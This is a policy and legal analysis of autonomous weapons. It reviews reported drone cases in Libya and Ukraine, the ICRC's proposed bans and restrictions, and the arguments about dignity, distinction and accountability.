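Armies are building such weapons largely because of radio jamming. The pilot of an ordinary drone needs to receive its video and send it commands by radio. An enemy who floods the frequencies they use with noise cuts the pilot off, often in the last part of the flight, when the drone is closest to enemy equipment. Jamming also blocks the satellite signals that drones navigate by. A drone that steers and navigates using its own camera and software is much harder to stop by jamming.

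In the first stage of this change, an operator picks a target on the screen and the drone finishes the attack on its own if it loses the link. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a Belarusian site's summary of another New York Times article, described the spread of these jamming-resistant drones among Ukrainian units in January 2026. They do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person has already chosen the target. According to Meduza, this was the only use of machine vision to reach a large scale before the new Russian drones appeared.

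A further stage removes the operator's choice of target as well. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises President Zelenskyy, says an operator can tell a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it detects. He expects Russia's long-range Shahed drones to start identifying targets this way too. He also expects Ukraine to need something similar for its deep strikes, because jamming will eventually make satellite navigation impossible across Russia, as it has across Ukraine.

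Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza reports no known deaths from the tests in Crimea.

Jamming also makes autonomous attacks harder to supervise and investigate. A supervisor cannot call off a strike when the link is jammed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that on a jammed mission nobody can check what the drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. In the Bakhmut test, for example, the people who launched the drones had to send pilots to find out what they had hit.

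### Swarms in Ukraine and targeting software in Iran

Some other reported attacks may not have been autonomous killings, although they sound like it. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine was using software that lets drones coordinate their attacks. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* describes a night mission in which three drones flew towards a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strikes. A senior officer and the software's maker said that Ukraine had carried out swarm attacks for much of the previous year, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288*. But if soldiers had chosen the position as the target, the software determined only the timing, and the drones were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here.

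The reports from the US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026 are mostly about decision-support systems. In an AFP article carried by Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day there, which he cites as an example of AI's growing role in generating targets. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Many officers can share the work, so the figure does not prove that anyone approved strikes without looking. But it explains why Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, in the same article, asks how to make sure operators use their own judgement rather than simply approving the software's recommendations.

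AFP mentions in passing that analysts have noted the deployment of autonomous weapons in the US attacks on Iran, but it identifies no weapon or victim, so this cannot count as a fourth case. The targeting software falls outside the appeal's red line, even when officers approve its proposals hastily. There is a good argument that hasty approval is morally no better than an autonomous attack, but that argument supports drawing the red line elsewhere.

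### Four readings of the line

Whether machines had already targeted people by August 2026 depends on the definition. People have used "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" and similar phrases to mean at least four different things.

| Where the line runs | Libya, 2020 | Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a weapon built to hunt people | Unproven: the drone can do it, but nobody has shown that it did | Crossed, if the drone-maker's account is true | Not crossed: the drone was looking for objects | Crossed by anti-personnel mines, if lying in wait counts |
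| Killing people with a weapon aimed at objects | Unproven | Possibly, if anyone was in the truck | Crossed, on the Ukrainian evidence | Crossed by anti-vehicle mines |
| Attacking without final human approval | Unproven | Crossed, if the account is true | Crossed, on the Ukrainian evidence | Crossed |
| Routine use at scale | Not crossed | Not crossed: a single test | Not crossed by this strike alone | Crossed decades ago |

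The appeal is most naturally read as referring to weapons built to target people, which matches the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons of this kind. They differ technically from older loitering munitions, which typically home in on radar signals. As Kallenborn pointed out, a child walking down a street does not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. Software that looks for soldiers, however, might mistake the child for one.

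The Kargu-2 is the clearest example of such a weapon. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that its makers designed it to select and engage human targets. He adds that its cameras may not recognise an unconscious soldier, or may mistake a farmer guarding his land with a rifle for a fighter. But owning such a weapon does not cross a line about targeting people, and there is no proof that anyone in Libya used it to select and engage people. Of the three cases, only the Bakhmut test could have crossed that line.

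Guterres and Spoljaric almost certainly did not mean that a weapon aimed at objects crosses the line whenever it kills people, because they would then have been warning about something that had been going on for decades. By that standard the Zaporizhzhia strike crossed the line, but so did the earlier killings that Gisel acknowledged, and so does any anti-vehicle mine that destroys a lorry and kills its driver.

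One reading counts **any attack without final human approval**. This is closest to what Castellanos-Jankiewicz means, and it is the easiest to apply, because it requires only that nobody approved the particular strike. It also covers many cases, including a naval gun in automatic mode shooting down a missile with nobody aboard. Another is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1980s that can circle for up to nine hours and dive at any enemy radar it detects. The UN panel listed a Harpy among the weapons sent to Libya in breach of the embargo, in the same table as the Kargu-2, but the headlines were about the Kargu-2. Most people evidently see a machine attacking a radar as different from a machine attacking a person.

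**Routine use at scale.** On this reading, a single test or strike is a warning, and the line is crossed only when armies use such weapons routinely. Beskrestnov's account suggests that Russia is getting close. He says that it has put AI on the Molniya, its cheapest drone, "across the entire frontline", and that another AI-guided model, the V2U, attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. He advises the Ukrainian president, so he is not a neutral source, and it is unclear how many of these drones choose their own targets. The targets he mentions are also objects, so even if he is right, his account doesn't show that Russia routinely uses autonomous weapons against people.

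If anti-personnel mines count, machines began targeting people generations ago, and the world cannot now be "dangerously close" to that point. Gisel's exception for mines is reasonable, since a mine stays where someone put it and does not search for anyone, but it means that the appeal is about weapons that do search for people.

The Zaporizhzhia strike, the case with the best evidence, did not target people. The Bakhmut test reportedly did, but there is almost no evidence for it. "Dangerously close" was therefore a defensible description of what anyone could confirm in August 2026, although it was about two years out of date if Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth.

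### The view that use is unconfirmed or exceptional

The ICRC is the most important of those who decline to say that machines have already targeted people. A day after the New York Times article, and more than two months after the New Scientist one, Gisel said the ICRC had no confirmed evidence. The organization works on both sides of a front, so endorsing one army's false accusation against another would do it serious harm.

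Others accept that such attacks may have occurred but regard them as exceptional. AFP reported in mid-November that the weapons under discussion in Geneva were not yet in widespread use. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives could in future "completely push aside" the people who now choose targets. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a fully automated version of Ukraine's interceptor drones did not exist yet, although Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices". Those interceptors target other drones, so even a fully automated version would not cross the line in the appeal.

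Nasu considers the search for a first victim misguided from a humanitarian point of view, because the legal test is whether an attack spared civilians and soldiers who could no longer fight, and an attack can fail that test with or without a human at the controls. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but the question still matters for Guterres and Spoljaric, who were making a moral claim about machines targeting people and expected governments to act before that happened.

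Another problem with waiting for confirmation is that the evidence may be hard to get. Investigators learned what they did about the Zaporizhzhia drones because some failed to explode and their software was not encrypted. An army that wanted to hide how its drones select targets could easily encrypt the software. Kallenborn had said of Libya that no one would issue a press release about the first use of autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, a man who makes the drones may have disclosed it at a press event two years afterward.

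## The prohibitions and restrictions that the ICRC proposes

Guterres and Spoljaric called for a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions, and the ICRC has published a detailed proposal for both. The proposal would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the use of all others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

The ICRC first raised concerns about these weapons in 2011 and began asking for international limits in 2015, without saying whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. The ICRC (2021) then called for binding law in a position dated 12 May, which set out the bans and restrictions it still proposes. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, called the position nuanced and expected it to guide many states, according to Defense One (2021). He thought it drew on the views of both campaigners, some of whom wanted a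 total ban, and the US government, which preferred to rely on existing law.

The proposal has become firmer since 2021, when the ICRC listed several of the restrictions as examples, after the words "such as". In March 2024 it drafted treaty provisions in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. By March 2026 it said that new rules "must" contain both bans and must strictly constrain all other autonomous weapons.

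### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

The first ban is on autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In its 2024 draft, the ICRC turned this into two requirements. The user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, especially what will trigger it to apply force, and must also be able to predict and limit its effects.

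Under the ICRC's proposal, a weapon would be illegal unless its user understood both what would trigger it and what effects it would have. This would rule out a buried device that explodes under anything heavier than two tonnes, because the user might have no idea what will drive over it. It would also rule out a drone with inscrutable software released over an empty desert, because the user cannot say what would make it strike, even if they can be fairly sure that it will harm nobody.

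The ban covers how people use a weapon as well as its design. A drone that searches for troop carriers may be predictable inside a closed military zone but unpredictable on a road that civilian lorries use. The ICRC compares launching a weapon without knowing how it will behave to "blind firing". It expects users to know how the sensors work, how darkness and weather affect them, and how an enemy might fool them, just as someone dropping a laser-guided bomb needs to know that smoke can block the laser.

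It is hardest to say what this means for machine learning, in which developers train software on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In most known military uses, developers freeze the software after training so that it no longer changes. Even then, its makers may be unable to explain why it identifies a pattern of pixels as a tank, or to predict how it will handle a scene unlike its training data. A system with "online learning" keeps changing in the field, so the weapon used in an attack differs somewhat from any version that was tested.

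The ICRC would clearly ban weapons that use online learning to select targets. Its position on systems whose software is frozen before use is less clear. In the body of its 2026 paper, the ICRC worries mainly about weapons whose functioning can change after an attack begins. In the closing list of rules, it names weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable and does not distinguish frozen software from software that keeps learning. The distinction matters a great deal because a drone that recognises vehicles through a camera probably relies on a trained model.

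Experts are divided too. SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, asked a group made up mostly of lawyers about a series of hypothetical weapons. One was a loitering munition that recognised tanks using hand-written rules and was right 85% of the time. An updated version used machine learning and was right 95% of the time. About half of the group would have prohibited the updated version despite its greater accuracy, because its users could not understand it well enough to anticipate what it would do. The other half thought that tight limits on time and area could make up for this. Almost no one in the group defended online learning, in which a weapon keeps learning while in use.

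The experts who would forbid the updated version have to accept a weapon that makes three times as many mistakes. They can reply that a commander can plan around mistakes that follow from known rules. That is reasonable if the weapon always confuses tanks with bulldozers, but less so if it fails at random.

Swarms raise a similar problem because drones that react to one another may behave in ways that nobody programmed. A commander would then have to rely on probabilities alone, and the ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that this would be enough. Artillery officers also work with probabilities, but they have long experience of where shells fall, and nobody has comparable experience of swarms.

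### Weapons that target people

The other proposed ban is on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. In 2021 the ICRC proposed to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". A missile that destroys a tank applies force to the crew, so a court could have read this as a ban on many anti-tank weapons. The ICRC's 2024 draft instead bases the ban on what triggers the weapon. It would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted words come almost unchanged from the treaty against anti-personnel mines and would cover a tripwire. The target-profile wording would cover a drone that recognises a human shape from a distance.

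The ban extends to weapons "used" in this way, so an army could not avoid it by buying an anti-vehicle drone and loading a target profile for people. It makes no exception for enemy soldiers or for battlefields without civilians. The ICRC's reasons are partly ethical and partly legal, since soldiers can surrender or be wounded at any moment.

The 2024 draft would have prohibited developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using anti-personnel autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a shorter paragraph to the expert group, whose own draft had no such ban. The ICRC's paragraph mentions only developing and using the weapons. Read literally, it would let a government buy them abroad and stockpile them.

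*Targeting people* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, had already argued for a ban on targeting people but stressed that this would not be enough. A weapon that targets only vehicles can still hit the wrong vehicle or kill people beside the right one. The ICRC's restrictions are meant to address these risks.

### Limits on all other autonomous weapons

The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars. Armies would have to use other weapons against objects that are lawful targets only for a time, such as a hotel where troops are staying or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Objects that are military by nature tend to be easier to recognise. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that listens for a particular type of submarine.

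This limit would rule out the warehouse-hunting drones that Beskrestnov described. In SIPRI's exercise, more than half of the experts agreed that autonomous weapons should never attack objects whose status depends on how someone is using them. Others thought armed pick-up trucks, for example, could be acceptable targets under strict conditions.

The limits on duration and area reduce how much ground the person launching a weapon has to know about. For example, a drone might fly at 100 kilometres an hour with a sensor that covers a strip 200 metres wide. In 30 minutes it flies 50 kilometres and searches 10 square kilometres, assuming it never covers the same ground twice. In two minutes it flies about 3.3 kilometres and searches about 0.67 square kilometres. Whoever launches it for half an hour has to know what is in an area 15 times as large. If there is one civilian lorry per square kilometre,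 the longer flight will pass over about ten of them, and the shorter one probably one or none.

Time would still matter if the drone had to stay within the smaller area. In half an hour it would sweep the same ground 15 times, and by the last sweep its user's information would be half an hour old. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes and 25 kilometres in thirty. For a two-minute flight, a commander needs to know about traffic close to the target, but during a half-hour flight a car could arrive under the drone from another town.

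The ICRC gives no maximum time or area, and a single figure would make little sense for both a drone over farmland and a mine at sea. Most of SIPRI's experts tolerated a munition that could hunt tanks for two hours without supervision, provided no civilians were in the area.

A cap on the number of strikes would limit how much force can follow from one human decision. Each strike changes the scene, as crews abandon their vehicles and medics arrive, so an assessment made at launch becomes less reliable with every strike. The ICRC cites the treaty on cluster munitions as a precedent. That treaty exempts weapons from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten submunitions and meet other conditions, such as that each submunition can engage a single target and destroy itself. The ICRC does not propose a number for autonomous weapons.

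The ICRC's most demanding restriction would confine these weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects, such as the high seas far from shipping lanes or a fenced military compound. According to SIPRI, the United States told the Geneva talks in 2023 that such a rule could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective". Troops defending a town might do less harm with an accurate autonomous weapon and a small warhead than with the alternatives.

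The ICRC's wording on this point has changed. In its 2024 draft, the ICRC asked for limits on time, place and situation, "including to avoid concentrations of civilians". That wording might permit an attack near an isolated farmhouse, but the 2026 version would not. Taken literally, the 2026 version would also stop an army from using an autonomous gun to shoot down rockets over a city, where there are always civilians. Negotiators would almost certainly have to write an exception for that use.

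Finally, a person should be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and switch it off. The ICRC proposed this without qualification in 2021, but added "to the maximum extent feasible" in the later papers. If supervision is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The 2024 draft also requires a backup, such as a battery that runs out, that stops the weapon from working as an autonomous weapon once it has served its purpose.

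Jam-resistant drones could therefore remain legal, which makes the proposal more realistic but also easier to evade. An army that always expects jamming can always say that supervision was not feasible. The existing duty to take precautions partly addresses this problem, because on the ICRC's reading it may require the commander to use another weapon.

Supervision also has to involve more than giving an operator a screen and a button. Gisel told Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that people trust automated systems more when tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers usually are. He was talking about targeting software, but a sailor with two seconds to veto a strike has the same problem.

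### Three weapons tested against the rules

A ship's missile-defence gun, a munition that hunts radars and a swarm that hunts soldiers would fare very differently.

| Rule | Missile-defence gun | Radar-hunting munition | Swarm hunting soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users predict its effects? | Yes, with proper testing | Yes, if it can tell military radars from civilian ones | Doubtful |
| Does it target people? | No | No | Yes |
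| Are its targets military by nature? | Yes | Yes | The rule covers only objects |
| Time, area and number of strikes | The ship's surroundings, while a threat lasts | The user must set limits before launch | No limit makes it legal |
| Are civilians absent? | Usually, on the open sea | Depends on where the radar is | Makes no difference |
| Can someone stop it? | Yes, the crew | Only with a data link, otherwise it must neutralise itself | Makes no difference |
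| **Result** | **Allowed within limits that navies mostly observe already** | **Restricted** | **Banned** |

The gun is the easiest case, although its crew would have to be more careful in a busy strait than in mid-ocean.

Whether the radar-hunting munition would meet the restrictions depends on the mission. A 20-minute flight over an isolated air-defence site could satisfy all of them. The Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, and a patrol of that length over inhabited areas would break several.

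The ICRC's proposal would ban a swarm of autonomous weapons that targets people, even in an empty desert with a supervisor watching. If the swarm were reprogrammed to target tanks, that ban would no longer apply, and the swarm's legality would depend on whether anyone could predict what it would do. If soldiers chose every target themselves, the proposal would not cover it.

### Borderline cases

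Some ethicists would say that a machine that kills a tank's crew is no better than one that kills infantry. The ICRC has never fully settled this question. In a note to its 2021 position, it quotes earlier work acknowledging that ethical concerns "could also be raised" about inhabited military targets, such as aircraft and vehicles. A few of SIPRI's experts thought crewed tanks should perhaps be off limits. The present wording does not put them off limits, because a tank's target profile represents the vehicle rather than the people inside it.

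A soldier on a motorcycle is harder to classify. A moving motorcycle always has a rider, so a profile of one arguably represents a person. This question probably doesn't need to be settled, because the limit on targets would exclude most motorcycles, which are not military by nature. That is a good reason to keep the two rules together, since a treaty with only the ban would give armies a reason to describe people as vehicles.

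The ban is hardest to defend when soldiers are in the open or in a trench and there are no civilians for miles. SIPRI described a munition that could search for up to 20 minutes for soldiers in trenches where radio links did not work, and its experts were evenly split. Opponents said that no sensor could reliably recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier. Supporters replied that existing practice allows some delay between checking a target and hitting it, so a short enough flight could be lawful. The ICRC would ban the munition regardless of flight time and accept that armies would sometimes have to forgo a lawful attack.

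All the experts rejected a weapon that would classify civilians as joining the fighting, and attack them, if they were armed and had an "offensive posture".

Suppose a drone searches for one particular general by facial recognition. The ICRC suggested in 2021 that a weapon is autonomous if no person chooses the specific target, and here a person has chosen the general. But the user does not know when or where the drone will strike, or whether it will find the right man. The ICRC listed armed quadcopters with facial recognition among possible future autonomous weapons, so it would probably want to ban this one, and a treaty should do so explicitly.

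A small change may be enough to turn a legal weapon into a banned one. The ICRC reported in 2021 that some remote-controlled "sentry guns" at borders already selected human targets by themselves, but that a person had to authorise each shot. Removing that requirement might take only a software update or a change of orders. The 2024 draft would let states exempt a weapon from the restrictions whenever they use it without its autonomous mode. This is sensible, but an outsider would struggle to check whether the mode was off.

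Anti-personnel mines also pose a problem because the ban on targeting people, read literally, covers them. Several military powers refused to give up these mines in 1997 and might be reluctant to do so through a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### How anyone would test predictability

According to a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, states have defined forbidden weapons by their physical description, function, effects or use. An inspector can establish most of these by examining the weapon, but predictability also depends on who is using it. The engineer who trained a drone's software may understand it well enough to predict what the drone will do, while the soldier who launches it does not. The ICRC's draft refers only to "a human user", without specifying which user.

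The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" but sets no numerical threshold. Many of SIPRI's experts considered 85% accuracy too low in any circumstances. Others would accept it if the weapon fell harmlessly to the ground whenever it failed. The experts agreed only that a weapon with an accuracy of 50% or less would probably be indiscriminate everywhere.

An accuracy figure also means little unless we know where the weapon will be used. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 5% of other vehicles for tanks. It will never pick the wrong vehicle on a range with only tanks, but on a road with one tank and 19 lorries, it will on average pick out about one of each, so about half of its strikes will be mistakes.

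Proving that errors are rare takes a lot of testing. After 300 trials without a false match, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, under conditions that resemble the real ones. An enemy may paint, heat or disguise vehicles to make the real conditions differ from those in the tests.

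The ICRC relies mainly on legal reviews, in which a government checks a new weapon before adopting it. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC adds that a government must repeat the review if learning software changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets. The ICRC also urged the expert group, in its working paper, to keep a requirement for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". However, governments would be reviewing their own weapons. The ICRC wants states to back the treaty with criminal penalties, but it would not delay the bans until states agree on how to verify compliance.

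One practical method is to start from a mission and work out what the weapon must be able to do. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) wrote a set of fictional military situations for this in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*. Users can make the intelligence less reliable, add civilians or cut communications, then ask how accurate the sensors must be, how precisely the weapon must stay within its boundary and whether someone must be able to override it. Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as an ordinary one used for the same purpose. They deliberately leave the answers to governments, which may well reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

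## The arguments for new law and the replies

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Poor sensors alone cannot justify such a strict rule, so supporters of new law also appeal to dignity, responsibility and international stability. Their critics reply that the laws of war already cover the real dangers and that a ban could lead to more deaths.

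### Dignity

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) distinguished between whether machines can lawfully target people and whether they should. As the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, he had urged states in 2013 to suspend work on autonomous weapons until they agreed how to deal with them. By 2017 he had concluded that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people, even if they became better at targeting than soldiers and could save many lives.

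Heyns's argument starts from the rule that nobody may take a life arbitrarily. He borrows the philosopher Peter Asaro's premise that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has deliberated about it. Nobody can delegate that deliberation to a machine, because nobody has the authority to kill without deliberating. Someone who programs or launches an autonomous weapon is deciding about hypothetical people in circumstances that do not exist yet. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, under which judges must sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers think such a law violates the right to life because no judge considers whether the particular person should die.

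Heyns also points out that soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. In December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, caught up with a crippled Allied bomber and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down. A machine set to use all the force the law allows would have fired. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that the algorithms in these weapons reduce people to data points. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, most writing on the subject concludes from such arguments that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control should be illegal.

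The usual reply is that the victim dies either way. The roboticist Ronald Arkin adds that soldiers have a "dismal record" of obeying the laws of war, and that if machines did better, using them would be morally required. Trabucco and Heller summarise his reasons in *Beyond the Ban*. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, and it feels no fear, hatred or exhaustion. Trabucco and Heller argue that banning such a machine would mean preferring more deaths to fewer just because humans were doing the killing.

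Heyns answers that the prospect of dying this way harms people while they are alive, because it takes away the hope that an enemy might show mercy. This claim is hard to test, and the civilians of Kherson may not have taken any comfort from knowing that human pilots were watching them. People under artillery fire cannot appeal to anyone's humanity either, and *Robots and Respect* (2016) argues on these grounds that autonomous weapons show enemies no less respect than the weapons armies already accept. Sharkey (2018) thinks autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways, but concludes that other weapons do too and that opponents should not rely on dignity alone.

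The comparison with the death penalty is also weakened, as Heyns partly acknowledges, by the fact that soldiers don't have to consider the individual as judges do. The laws of war let commanders attack enemy soldiers because of their status, even when those soldiers are asleep and threaten nobody. If killing were lawful only after considering the individual, much of ordinary warfare would be illegal.

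Heyns wants human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, though not necessarily before every shot, and he would allow autonomous weapons that remain under meaningful human control. It then matters how specific the human decision was. An officer who has watched a trench all morning and launches a drone at it for two minutes has thought about the people in it, while one who sends the same drone to patrol a valley all day has not thought about anyone in particular. On this reading, concern for dignity supports tight limits on time and area at least as well as it supports an absolute ban.

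*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as their targets, because authorisation and routine wear down the users' moral restraint. If true, this would matter even to someone who cares only about outcomes, since it predicts more violence. But Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, complains that two of his critics, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, never explain why killing by machines that cannot value life would make wars more violent. He doesn't think mercy settles the matter, because sparing lawful targets has unintended consequences and compassion comes mixed with bias and anger. He writes that he will happily join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they can't obey the law as well as soldiers.

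Better technology cannot refute the dignity argument, which is why *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends it to campaigners over arguments about accuracy. But anyone who relies on it has to accept, as Heyns openly does, that a ban might one day lead to deaths that machines would have prevented. For now this loss is hypothetical, because nobody has shown that a machine can target people better than soldiers can.

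### Telling soldiers from civilians

A weapon that looks for combatants among civilians faces the same difficulty as one that looks for a tank among lorries. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 people in a district are combatants, and a detector marks 95% of the combatants and 5% of the civilians. It marks 95 of each, so half the people it marks are civilians.

The result depends heavily on who is in the area and how the weapon uses its sensors. The figures below, like the example, are invented. In every row, a single sensor look marks 95% of combatants.

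| Situation | Combatants marked | Civilians marked | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 combatants among 2,000 people, 5% of civilians marked | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| Same district, 1% of civilians marked | 95 | 19 | 17% |
| 1,000 combatants among 2,000 people, 5% of civilians marked | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 100 combatants, 5% error, two looks must agree | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| 100 combatants, 5% error, ten looks and any one is enough | 100 | 762 | 88% |

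The two bottom rows use the same sensor. In the first of these, Arkin's patient machine looks again before it fires, and the civilian share falls from half to a twentieth. In the last row, a drone patrols the district and attacks whenever anything matches, so each pass gives it another chance to make a mistake. Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which they often won't be. A farmer carrying a long shovel may look like a rifleman every time. So a second look would help less than the table suggests, and repeated passes would add fewer new victims.

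*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) objects to treating such errors as a reason to ban a weapon. The principle of distinction regulates how people use weapons, and a use can be lawful even if it carries some risk of hitting civilians. In a war between uniformed armies, the weapon mainly has to recognise uniforms and equipment. The third row of the table supports this, since a mediocre detector does far less harm where half the people are combatants. The weapon also doesn't have to infer what soldiers are thinking to respect a surrender, because the law protects those who clearly express an intention to surrender, for instance by laying down their arms and raising their hands.

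The article's treatment of the wounded is less reassuring. The law protects people whom an attacker should have recognised as incapacitated, given the information reasonably available at the time. A helicopter crew is therefore expected to recognise less than an infantryman standing in the trench. For autonomous weapons, this standard could excuse almost anything that happens after launch, because the commander can't know that a soldier will be wounded ten minutes later. If an army were responsible only for what its weapons' cameras could detect, it would also have little reason to install better ones. The duty to take precautions limits these problems, but it is unclear how much that duty would require.

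Heller claims more broadly that the laws of war mostly follow a "machine logic" of visible categories, such as whether someone wears a uniform, which is how frightened soldiers manage to apply them. He admits exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Marta Bo replies that distinction and proportionality take more than recognising objects. Her argument is stronger for proportionality than for distinction, since it is hard to say why telling a pickup truck from a tank should need a human.

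Soldiers also make deadly mistakes. Trabucco and Heller report that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost. Experiments have found that people holding a gun are more likely to think that others are holding one. Schmitt (2013) recounts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* that in 1988 the computers on the USS Vincennes correctly showed that an approaching Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down.

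None of these figures can go into the table, because none of them is an error rate. The Afghan figure is the share of civilian casualties that came from misidentification. To calculate an error rate, we would also need to know how many civilians soldiers looked at and correctly left alone. Bo objects that nobody can compare machine errors with human errors without statistics on the human ones. Heller points to laboratory studies and records of shooting accuracy, but concedes that psychologists can't fully reproduce combat. Trabucco and Heller write that no systematic comparison of humans and machines exists, and they propose a research programme to produce one.

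Heller would put the burden on the state that wants to use the weapon to show that it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. Heyns would set a higher standard, since people expect more of machines than of frightened soldiers. To meet either standard, a government would need data comparing the weapon with soldiers, which nobody seems to have.

Even if autonomous weapons and soldiers had the same error rate, they would not be equally safe, because ten thousand drones running the same software would all be prone to the same mistake, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary. Gisel warned Gault that faster targeting also means faster mistakes. He was describing software that helps officers choose targets. A weapon that needs no approval also removes the officer who might have noticed the mistake.

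The argument from distinction therefore makes a good case for keeping such weapons away from civilians, but a weaker one for banning them everywhere. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* adds that the argument seems to imply that killing soldiers by machine is acceptable as long as civilians are safe, a view many campaigners reject.

### Responsibility when nobody is watching

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility, that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He says an army that drops this requirement treats its enemies like vermin. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

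Sparrow considers who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the army of that risk, and a machine that learns can act in ways they could not predict. Punishing the commanding officer would be unfair because the officer did not control the machine's choice. The machine itself cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares the situation with the use of child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to bear the blame themselves.

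This argument covers fewer weapons than people often assume, because Sparrow was writing about machines that act for their own reasons and revise their beliefs and goals. He says existing autonomous weapons are more like long-range artillery, where the officer who accepts the risk of a stray shell is responsible for where it lands. A drone that compares camera images with a target profile has no goals to revise. It may be unpredictable, but Sparrow says unpredictability is not the same as autonomy in his sense.

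Schmitt denies that there is an accountability gap. A person decides how to program the weapon and is accountable for programming it to commit war crimes. An operator who uses a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers where the two mix commits the crime of indiscriminate attack, and so does a superior who ordered it. A commander who knew of the plan and did nothing is also liable. This last rule, command responsibility, covers crimes by subordinates. A drone is not a subordinate in that sense, so the commander's liability depends on the crimes of the people who programmed or launched it.

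Other replies to Sparrow are more philosophical. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller share his assumptions about just war but argue that responsibility is not the crucial moral question. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) holds that there are no killer robots, "just us". IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long had doctrines for dealing with people who use others to do harm, and that these might extend to machines.

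Criminal law creates a difficulty, however, because the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court generally requires a prosecutor to prove that the accused meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably, while nobody is observing it, is unlikely to face prosecution.

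A hypothetical case helps show where Schmitt's answer works. An officer launches a drone into a jammed sector to hunt for armed men. The drone sends back no video, and the next day villagers find four people dead, two of them farmers.

If the officer knew that farmers were working there and that the drone could not tell a tool from a rifle, then Schmitt is right, because the launch itself was the crime. A prosecutor could prove it from the order, the target profile and the intelligence reports, without any footage of the strike. The intent requirement need not be an obstacle either, since the officer knew what would ordinarily follow.

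If the officer instead had good reason to think the sector was empty and the farmers came back without warning, there was probably no crime, but the same would be true if the officer had fired artillery. Sparrow accepts that wars involve accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

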